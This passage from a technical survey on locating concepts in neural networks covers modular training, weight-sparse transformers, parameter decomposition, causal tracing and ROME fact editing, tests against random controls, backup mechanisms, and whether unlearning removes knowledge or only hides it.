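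This works because the tracing calls and the arithmetic are on separate lines. In a neural network, a weight that helps to recognise both T-shirts and shirts is a single number, so nobody can move the T-shirt part of it elsewhere. Copying the weight into both modules keeps them working but produces the overlap that Pan and Rajan measured. Researchers have to change the training to get separate weights.

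An early technique for dividing a network into modules during training attached masks to its convolutional layers. The masks controlled how much each part contributed to each class. According to Ngo and colleagues, this doubled the training time and left the fully connected layers undivided. When they combined the modules without further training, accuracy fell by more than 40%.

MODA adds three goals to ordinary training: images of the same class should activate similar neurons, images of different classes should activate different ones, and each image should activate as few as possible. For the first two goals, MODA measures the cosine similarity between the layer's activations for two images. Suppose a bird image gives $(1,1,0,0)$ and a cat image gives $(0,1,1,0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 because both activate the second neuron, and training pushes it towards 0. After training,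 each class's module consists of the neurons that are often active for that class.

In the best cases, the modules contained an average of 2.1% of the original network's weights, shared 1.4%, and preserved its accuracy. MODA's modules had up to 24 times fewer weights and 37 times less overlap than the masks, and training took 22% less time. Sharing was highest in the early layers, which detect edges and textures that many classes need. Replacing a weak module with one from a better network raised accuracy on the module's class by 12% on average, without lowering average accuracy on the others.

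A programmer has to find scattered tracing calls before moving them into an aspect, whereas MODA gives each class its own neurons during training. This avoids the search, but only for concepts labelled before training.

### What a class label provides

A class has its own output to search from, and its label identifies which inputs express the concept. The label also identifies the controls, which are inputs that don't express the concept, such as images of shirts when the concept is "T-shirt". Together, the classes cover everything the network is meant to do, so the accuracy of all the modules combined is a complete test of the division.

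A concept like the capital of France has none of these advantages. A sentence about Paris can also be about rivers, politics and English grammar, and nobody has a list of concepts that covers all the information stored in a language model. Even with such a list, it would be a mistake to force every concept to use different neurons, because a model can reasonably use the same neurons to represent that Paris and Rome, though separate answers, are both capitals.

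### Training language models with separable parts

A label on the training text can substitute for a class label. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to each MLP block of a transformer, one for each subject they might want to remove. During training, text on virology, for example, always updated the virology modules but only sometimes updated the shared weights. Switching off the virology modules afterwards should remove most of what the model learned from that text.

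They compared switching off a module with leaving its text out of training. They scored each model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. In a small model trained on children's stories, switching off the module for stories about deadlines gave a score of 0.61 on those stories, while a model that had never seen them scored 0.65. Neither score is near zero because skill at other stories also helps with these. Subjects whose modules stayed on averaged 0.95. With modules switched off, models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters also scored close to models trained without the text.

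This kind of separation can slow a model's learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried several ways to confine biology knowledge to chosen weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. With an earlier method, the model finished training with about the same prediction error that a model trained on lightly filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through. The paper's own method gave a better balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping everything else.

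Training can also encourage compact circuits without any labels. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder to spread a concept over many of them.

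They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

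The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a searcher could check them all by hand. That is far fewer than the 100,000 that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, although the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. Some of the components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so sparse weights only reduce tangling.

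Single weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for a description of what each important weight responds to and tested the descriptions on new text. It found descriptions for up to 20–30% of the important nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. For an existing model, they suggest training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. A searcher could then look for a concept in the sparse model and test the result in the original, but the evidence for this is preliminary. Parameter decomposition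 avoids the second model by working directly on the original weights.

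## Splitting the weights into parts with one job each

Most of the methods so far locate activity by finding the neurons, latents or connections that matter while a network runs. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces of the weights themselves. Goodfire, where several of the method's developers work, calls a model's activations its "thoughts" and its weights "neural code".

Pan and Rajan couldn't divide a weight that served two classes. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by writing each weight as a sum of parts, ideally one for each job.

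### Writing a matrix as a sum

The method splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-1 matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder $\Delta$:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the input with one direction, $V_c$, multiplies another direction, $U_c$, by the result, and adds the product to the matrix's output.

Suppose a tiny matrix turns countries into capitals. France is the input (1, 1), Italy is (1, −1), Paris is the output (2, 2) and Rome is (2, 0). This matrix does the job, and the right-hand side shows one way to split it:

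$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first subcomponent turns France into Paris, and the second turns Italy into Rome. Each gives zero for the other country. The 2 in the top left corner is the sum of a 1 from each subcomponent, and the 0 beside it is the sum of a 1 and a −1. Someone looking at the weights one by one would not have seen either fact.

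The same matrix can be split in endless other ways. For example, each row could be its own subcomponent. France would then need both subcomponents, and removing the one for the top row would damage Rome as well as Paris.

### The four requirements

The method uses four requirements to choose among the possible splits. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain them in detail:

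| Requirement | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | Parts that imitate the network's output in some other way |
| Removing any combination of the subcomponents that an input doesn't need leaves the output the same | Parts that cancel one another or memorise single inputs |
| Each subcomponent is simple | One huge part that contains the whole network |
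| Each input needs few subcomponents | Wasteful splits, such as the one by rows |

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how necessary each one is at each token. Its estimate $g_c$ runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). Training then replaces $W$ with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\,\Delta\qquad\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. An essential subcomponent stays fully on, while an unnecessary one can be on, off or anything in between.

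The second requirement is the strictest. Bushnaq and colleagues show why it matters with a fake decomposition that has one part for every training input. Each part produces the right output for its own input while all the others are off. One more part, which is always off, makes the parts add up to the original weights. This decomposition is only a lookup table with no information about how the network works. It fails the second requirement because turning some of the other parts back on makes the output wrong.

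### From toy networks to a small language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its parts could span every matrix in the network, so each one took as much memory as the whole network. For each input, the method kept the parts with the highest estimated effect on the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) greatly reduced the memory needed by using rank-1 subcomponents, each confined to one matrix. It also introduced the learned estimates of necessity and tested them by setting the levels $m_c$ at random.

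Random levels rarely form the most damaging combination, so the adversarial version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, uses gradients to search for levels that change the predictions as much as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that many inputs need, because a rank-1 subcomponent can still have more than one job. For example, if two subcomponents write to the same direction, their sum is still rank-1, so a single subcomponent could do both jobs.

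Bushnaq and colleagues used this version on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They provided room for 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only 9,972, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

When they varied the number of parts allowed from half to four times that amount, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the entries they were given and split concepts more finely as they grew. Someone searching for a concept among the weight parts therefore has less reason to worry that its location depends on how many parts were allowed.

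The decomposition also provides units for attention, which has no neurons. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to the last few tokens. The pair spans several heads, so a search that treated heads as units could have found only the strongest head.

Both subcomponents in this pair are active on almost every token. According to a comment in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble separating several such circuits in the same layer. Software reconnaissance has the same difficulty with code that runs in every test.

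### How well the decomposition holds up

The second requirement can greatly change which subcomponents a search finds. For example, the model continues "< u , v" with a closing ">". Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that predict the bracket when all the others are off. Removing just two of them from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, so they clearly matter. But the set of 14 failed completely when an adversary could switch some of the others back on. For the same prediction after "< u", the set found with such an adversary in mind had 162 subcomponents.

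The full decomposition only partly meets the requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps towards the worst combination, and 40 after 320 steps. They argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

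The subcomponents that the method marks as needed also lack some of the original model's ability. With only those switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training, compared with 82% when all the subcomponents were on.

Repeated runs don't find the same parts, either. Bushnaq and colleagues matched subcomponents from two runs with different random seeds and compared their directions by cosine similarity. The average was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally good ways to split a network. If so, a subcomponent's index number means little outside the run that produced it.

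They also edited one subcomponent, which is active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons.

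### Attempts on larger models

The developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in the May 2026 post that announced this work, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

A test published in September suggests the opposite. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran the adversarial version on one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a judge model four texts that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

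| Model | Adversarial version | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues trained the adversarial decompositions themselves, so the method's developers might have got better results. But even when weak activations were ignored, which helps the method on small models, its results on the two largest models were close to chance.

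Their own method ties each subcomponent to an SAE-like latent and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's predictions. They used it to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, but in a weaker sense, because the method drops the first two requirements. The parts need not add up to the original weights, and nothing in the training makes them safe to remove in any combination.

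In a removal test on the Qwen matrix, deleting the subcomponents linked to a chosen SAE latent concentrated the change on that latent 6.7 times more than deleting random subcomponents did. Even so, only about 5% of the total change in latents was in the chosen one.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) studies models with up to 27 billion parameters, but it aims to find units with few connections so that circuits can be extracted more efficiently. The 67-million-parameter model still seems to be the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed under all four requirements.

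### Decomposing only what the target data uses

Someone looking for one concept doesn't need the other 9,000 subcomponents, so *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits only the weights that matter for chosen inputs.

The obvious way to do this is to run the ordinary method on those inputs alone, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) does. The trouble is that the inputs leave most of the answer open. In the matrix for capitals, suppose the only input is France. This subcomponent also turns France into Paris:

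$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

But it also maps Italy to Paris. Subtracting it from the original matrix would remove the answer for France and also change the answer for Italy from (2, 0) to (0, −2). We can't detect this mistake using only data about France.

Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of data. The target data contains the inputs to explain, and the non-target data is a sample of the model's general training text. The remainder $\Delta$ becomes a catch-all for everything the target data doesn't use:

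| | Target data | Non-target data |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder $\Delta$ | The adversary can remove any amount of it | Always fully on |
| Subcomponents | Must reproduce the model's predictions without relying on $\Delta$ | Can contribute alongside $\Delta$ |
| Penalty for each subcomponent needed | Yes | Yes |

The penalty on both streams largely determines which mechanisms stay in the subcomponents and which move into $\Delta$. A mechanism that works only on non-target data ends up in $\Delta$, where it avoids the penalty. The remaining subcomponents interfere as little as possible with other text, because such interference is penalized.

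Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried this on a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, one for each input. When they targeted three inputs, the method found exactly the three right mechanisms and needed about a fifth as many training steps as a full decomposition.

The two streams of data in targeted decomposition are much like software reconnaissance's runs with and without a function, although the paper doesn't mention that method. In software reconnaissance, the methods in the code already exist and the programmer only needs to record which ones ran, while targeted decomposition has to create its units as it sorts them. Targeted decomposition also keeps subcomponents that both streams use, whereas software reconnaissance's uniquely involved set leaves out shared code.

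However, the non-target data isn't a matched control. If the target is one sentence about the capital of France, the subcomponents could include parts that the network uses for capitals in general. Separating those parts requires a second, similar target.

### "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd"

NumPy and pandas are Python libraries that programmers nearly always import as `np` and `pd`, and language models learn to complete the import lines the same way. Vigouroux and Sharkey used only two target inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and each serves as a matched control for the other.

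They began with the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. To check consistency, they ran the method on both prompts together and then on each prompt alone. The joint run found 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched subcomponents from the single-prompt runs:

| Match for the joint run's subcomponents | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the NumPy run | 18 |
| Only in the pandas run | 19 |
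| In both runs | 32 |
| In neither run | 8 |

Two joint runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on the directions that the subcomponents read. They agreed less on the directions that the attention matrices write when determining which tokens a head attends to. Vigouroux and Sharkey think these directions can change together, as two programmers could change a message format without changing what their programs do.

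In the full decomposition of the same model, these inputs activate 1,708 subcomponents, so the number 77 doesn't measure how scattered the two completions are. The targeted method can merge subcomponents in a matrix into one when they always work together on the target data, and with only two short prompts, little in the data separates them.

The next experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method found 248 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each one separately and measured the effect on the two prompts and on more than 100,000 tokens of general text. Some subcomponents mattered only for NumPy, some only for pandas and some for both. A few of the shared ones also mattered in general text, including some that are active at the start of every line.

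Removing the subcomponents specific to either completion erased that completion and left the other intact, and the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model using only the two prompts. Those subcomponents reproduced the completions too, but removing them heavily damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text, much like the faulty subcomponent for France.

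They then rewired the model using two pairs of subcomponents in one layer, one pair in attention and one in the MLP block. In each pair, one subcomponent was specific to NumPy and the other to pandas. They swapped the output directions $U$ within each pair and adjusted their strength, but left the input directions $V$ unchanged. The model now completed "import numpy as" with `pd` and "import pandas as" with `np`, including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence was below 0.1, even where the model predicted `np` or `pd` for unrelated reasons.

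The swap is better evidence than the removals, because training never optimised for it and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs. If the subcomponents had only happened to matter for the prompts, swapping their outputs would probably not have swapped the answers. But each completion is a short, fixed string the model has memorised. A fact such as the capital of France can appear in many wordings and affects the answers to other questions, so it will probably be harder to edit this cleanly.

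### Extracting the code for CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for everything the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They used CSS files as the target data and removed the comments, which would have brought in the weights for English. The method found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7% as much computing power.

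A model made of these subcomponents alone behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, the reduced model mostly output "the".

That result shows that the 1,638 subcomponents are nearly enough for CSS, but not that they are specific to it. Many also help process other text, so deleting them all would damage the rest of the model. The general saving steps in Freemind, methods 5 and 6, pose the same problem.

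Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing one of these made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages. They didn't try to remove the model's whole ability to write CSS, which would have been a harder test.

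### Choosing the target data and finding backups

A targeted search can find only the subcomponents that the network uses on the target data, and the choice of data also affects how finely the method divides the weights. To find where the network stores the capital of France, the target data should include several wordings of the question, and probably the same questions about Italy. Very broad text would add more shared subcomponents and make the result harder to interpret.

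Backup mechanisms are harder to deal with. If two parts of a network can each produce the answer, the penalty favors keeping only one. The full version has this problem too, but the targeted version leaves the second mechanism in the remainder, where people are unlikely to look for it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such cases by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the subcomponents the input needs. If the parts left out of the reduced model contain a backup, the removal should do more damage in the reduced model. They trained a toy network to do the same copying task in two separate layers, and the test correctly showed that the decomposition had missed many of the duplicates.

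The test found signs of missing backups for CSS, but not for NumPy or pandas. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents because the backup has to compensate almost completely in the full model. Anyone who wants to erase a fact should therefore also check whether the edited model can still produce it.

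## Testing a location by removing or editing it

Some of the candidate units a search finds may be there by chance or because they do a related job. In software, a searcher can check the candidates with the removal rule that Eaddy and colleagues used for Rhino. Under this rule, a piece of code stays on the list only if removing the feature would mean removing or changing that code.

For autosave, this rule gives a slightly different answer from Rubin and Chechik's gold set. Removing autosave would delete methods 1 and 2 and the lines of method 4 that read the autosave settings and set the timer. Method 3 would stay, except for any lines that serve only automatic saves, because manual saving also calls it.

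A programmer can work this out without deleting anything, because the source code shows that the manual save calls method 3. Someone searching a network has to change the neurons and observe the output, and the result applies only to the inputs they tried.

### Four tests and their controls

Suppose a search has picked 20 neurons in GPT-2 small as the location of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. These tests ask progressively more of them:

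| Test | Result that supports the location | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The score of "Paris" falls when the neurons are off | Ablating 20 other neurons |
| Insertion | Copying the neurons' activations from the sentence about France into the one about Italy makes the model answer "Paris" | Copying the activations of 20 other neurons |
| Weight edit | Changing only these neurons' weights makes the model say that the capital of France is Rome | The same kind of edit to 20 other neurons |
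| Wider checks | The new answer appears in other wordings and affects related questions, while unrelated answers stay the same | The unedited model's answers |

Ablation tests whether the neurons are necessary for the answer, and insertion tests whether their activity is enough to produce it. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a neuron that detects the word "capital" may be necessary for the model to answer "Paris", but copying its activation into the sentence about Italy would change nothing, because the neuron is already active there.

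Ablation and insertion affect one run at a time, but a weight edit stays in the model, so the searcher can then test the edited model on other prompts. If the edit changed the fact itself, the model should also complete "The French president works in the city of" with "Rome". If only the original sentence gets the new answer, the edit has probably attached "Rome" to that sentence's wording.

The unrelated questions should include some on topics close to the fact, such as the capital of Belgium. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* found that removing unwanted knowledge from a model can also destroy harmless knowledge with little effect on standard benchmark scores.

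Random neurons are a weak control because most of them are barely active on the sentence. The chosen neurons can easily lower the score of "Paris" more than each of 99 random sets does, even though chance would produce that result only about once in 100 tries. Fairer comparisons use neurons from the same layers with similar activity, or the best candidates from another search method. In Mamba-2, a rival set of heads did at least as much damage as the set the probe had chosen.

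### Causal tracing and fact editing

The best-known attempt to locate facts and then edit them comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure using the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
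2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but put back the original output of the MLP blocks at one token and a few neighbouring layers. Repeat this for every token and layer.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{restored}-p_{noisy}}{p_{normal}-p_{noisy}}$$

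If restoring the blocks around layer 6 raised the probability to 0.40, the effect would be $0.399/0.922\approx0.43$. This is a kind of insertion test. It shows where activations carry enough information to recover the answer, but it doesn't test any weights directly.

On average, Meng and colleagues found large effects in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in this example). They therefore edited facts there, using a method called ROME. It treats the matrix of output weights in one MLP block as a memory that returns a certain value $v$ for a certain input $k$, and adds a rank-1 matrix that changes the value by $u$. Leaving out a correction that helps to protect other inputs, the new matrix is

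$$W'=W+\frac{u\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

The tiny matrix that turned countries into capitals shows how this works. France was the input (1, 1), Paris the output (2, 2) and Rome the output (2, 0). Changing the capital of France to Rome takes $u=(0,-2)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

France now gives (2, 0), which is Rome. Italy, the input (1, −1), still gives Rome because it is perpendicular to France.

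The formula would work just as well if the matrix had never stored anything about France, because the edit only has to add a vector large enough to outweigh the other layers' outputs.

### Where tracing and editing disagree

Meng and colleagues chose their layers using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They used 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

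They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{p_{after}(\text{new answer})-p_{before}(\text{new answer})}{1-p_{before}(\text{new answer})}$$

An edit that raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, scores $0.88/0.98\approx0.90$.

A larger tracing effect at a layer did not generally go with a higher rewrite score there, which is evidence against the idea that facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

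ROME's success accounts for part of this result. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves tracing little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, and varied what the edit had to achieve. Their example was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain":

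| Editing problem | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard one) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noisy |

Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained. The pattern also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a localisation method that set activations to zero.

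The clearest positive relation appeared in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained an extra 3% of the variation. Fact forcing is the editing problem most like causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the right answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up over several others. They admit this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Their experiments cover only short English statements of fact and two fairly small models.

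### What causal tracing can still tell a searcher

Causal tracing could still be right about where the information is, despite these results. A programmer can disable autosave by changing the general saving step, even though the autosave code is elsewhere. Hase and colleagues similarly distinguish where activations carry a fact during a run, which tracing shows, from where to intervene to change it.

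Tracing also helped find useful editing locations on average. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues note, though, that checking this for each fact would give stronger evidence.

Recent work on removing knowledge gives some support to locating weights before editing them. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested LOCUS, a method that changes only weights selected by a causal search, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After editing with less restricted methods, simple probes could still recover the right answer from Qwen3-8B's activations about 67–68% of the time. After LOCUS, they recovered it 31.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

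That is a large difference, but LOCUS may differ from the other methods in more than its choice of weights. Applying the same kind of update to an equally large random set of weights would show how much the location contributes. The selected region also spans about half the model's depth, so it is much less precise than a short list of neurons.

### Editing at random locations

Interpretability researchers often edit the location they have found and treat a successful edit as confirmation that the location is correct. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong this evidence is, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They followed an earlier study that trained a probe on each head and selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. To make the model more truthful, that study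 added a vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones.

At first, the location seemed to pass a test against random heads, because editing the 16 selected heads scored significantly better than making the same kind of edits to 16 random sets of heads. The score multiplied how truthful the answers were by how informative they were, so noncommittal answers couldn't score well.

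Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train an edit for each set of heads, to find how well editing each location could work at best. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but editing random sets often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked equally well alone. None of the five had stood out in the probe's results.

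The first comparison was misleading because the edits were built from the same activation differences used in the search. A head with a weak difference got a poor edit, even if a better one would have worked. A fair comparison with random locations therefore has to look for the best edit at each location.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone provides little or no evidence of location. Their experiment supports this, but it is weaker evidence about whether truthfulness has a location at all. Training on thousands of pairs of answers can teach a model new behaviour as well as bring out what it already has. Also, each edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a random head may pass on information that other heads supply.

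Edits with little room for tuning, such as Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of the NumPy and pandas subcomponents, are better evidence.

### Searching by entity and by relation

"The capital of France is" contains an entity (France) and a relation (being the capital of). Causal tracing usually adds noise to the entity. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the relation words in 1,207 factual statements. The strongest effects moved to higher MLP layers and to middle and upper attention layers.

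They also edited facts from both sides and compared the results. These are ROME's success rates in GPT-J:

| What the edit targeted | Success when tested by entity | Success when tested by relation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 31.0% | 100.0% |
| Entity | 100.0% | 91.4% |

Editing through the entity mostly carried over to the relation, but editing through the relation mostly did not carry over to the entity. When the relation was reworded, the entity edit succeeded only 74.5% of the time.

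Wei and colleagues conclude that models represent entities and relations separately. The editing results fit that view, but the tracing results may have a simpler explanation. Information about "France" enters at one token and information about "capital" at another, so damaging different words will reveal different routes to the answer. The choice of matched control raises the same issue, so anyone who reports where a fact is stored should also report which part of the question they changed.

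### Backups and self-repair

A network can have a backup that is hard to notice until another part fails. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the Mary-and-John sentences. When experimenters ablate these heads, backup heads do more of the copying, which researchers call self-repair. If Freemind had a backup, such as trying a second folder whenever it couldn't save to the first, a programmer could see the condition in the code.

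It can make an important unit look minor. Suppose unit A adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and unit B adds 1, but B adds 4 when A is off:

| Units ablated | A adds | B adds | Total | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A and B seem equally unimportant when tested separately, but testing them together shows that the answer depends entirely on the pair. A searcher can also ablate A while holding B at its original value of 1. The score then falls by 4, which is A's direct contribution. This drop is 3 larger than in the ordinary ablation, where B made up the difference.

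A transformer can partly compensate for a removed unit even without a backup unit, because it rescales the residual stream before reading from it. Removing one part therefore makes the remaining parts larger after rescaling. Suppose units A and B each add 3 to the stream in the direction of "Paris", and everything else adds 6 at right angles to it. After the stream is scaled to length 1, its component in the "Paris" direction is $6/\sqrt{6^2+6^2}\approx0.71$. Without A, it is $3/\sqrt{3^2+6^2}\approx0.45$. Removing A lowers the component by only 37%, although A supplied half of the signal.

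Two routes can also be redundant without any repair, if both are active and either is enough. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, so a small effect from one neuron is weak evidence that it is irrelevant. With 20 candidates there are only 190 pairs, so a searcher can test every pair, along with larger groups whose members seem to do the same job.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

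A programmer could stop automatic saving by deleting the one line in method 4 that puts the job on the timer's queue. Users wouldn't notice any difference from a full removal, but methods 1 and 2 would still be in the program, and putting the line back would restore autosave. The program would pass a test of its behavior alone, even though the removal would be unfinished under the removal rule.

Ablation in a network can have the same limited effect. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, switching off a single SAE latent for French in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French, but the model could still understand it. The latent was part of how the model produces French, so it would be a mistake to call it the location of the model's French.

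The difference matters most for unlearning, which is meant to remove unwanted knowledge, such as hazardous or private information, from a trained model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models after attempts to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also reports that a model can appear to have lost information on standard tests but still produce it when the questions change.

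*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that many leading unlearning methods worked mainly by creating a mismatch between the last layer's activations and the classifier that reads them. A simple probe on those activations could still separate the supposedly forgotten categories well.

However, recovering information doesn't always mean that removal failed. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information, so they may partly measure what it learned during the test. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) could restore a great deal even in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because general features from pretraining remained. A searcher should therefore run the same recovery test on a model that never learned the material, if one is available. Only recovery beyond that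 model's level suggests that the knowledge stayed behind.

Another option is to inspect the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues) uses vocabulary projection to find vectors in the weights that promote words related to a concept, and checks whether unlearning has changed them. If the vectors are almost unchanged, the model probably still holds the concept, even though it no longer appears in the answers. Even if they have changed, the model may still hold the knowledge in weights that the projection didn't identify.

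*LACUNA* (2026) addresses that uncertainty by training chosen weights to hold particular knowledge, which gives unlearning experiments something close to a gold set. Researchers can then check whether a method changes the right weights, though this doesn't establish that ordinary training stores knowledge in equally well-defined places.

### Interpreting combinations of results

A single test leaves several explanations open, and the combination of results often shows what to try next:

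| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation removes the answer, insertion produces it, and matched controls do neither | The units take part in producing the answer, though others may too | Look for a second set with the same effects |
| Ablation removes the answer but damages much else | The units do a general job, like the saving step that all of Freemind's saves share | Use a closer control, such as the capital of Italy |
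| Ablation has little effect, but insertion produces the answer | The model has a backup, or the insertion uses a route that the model normally doesn't | Ablate groups, and hold suspected backups at their original values |
| Ablation removes the answer, but insertion has no effect | The units are necessary but need others to work | Insert them together with their strongest connections |
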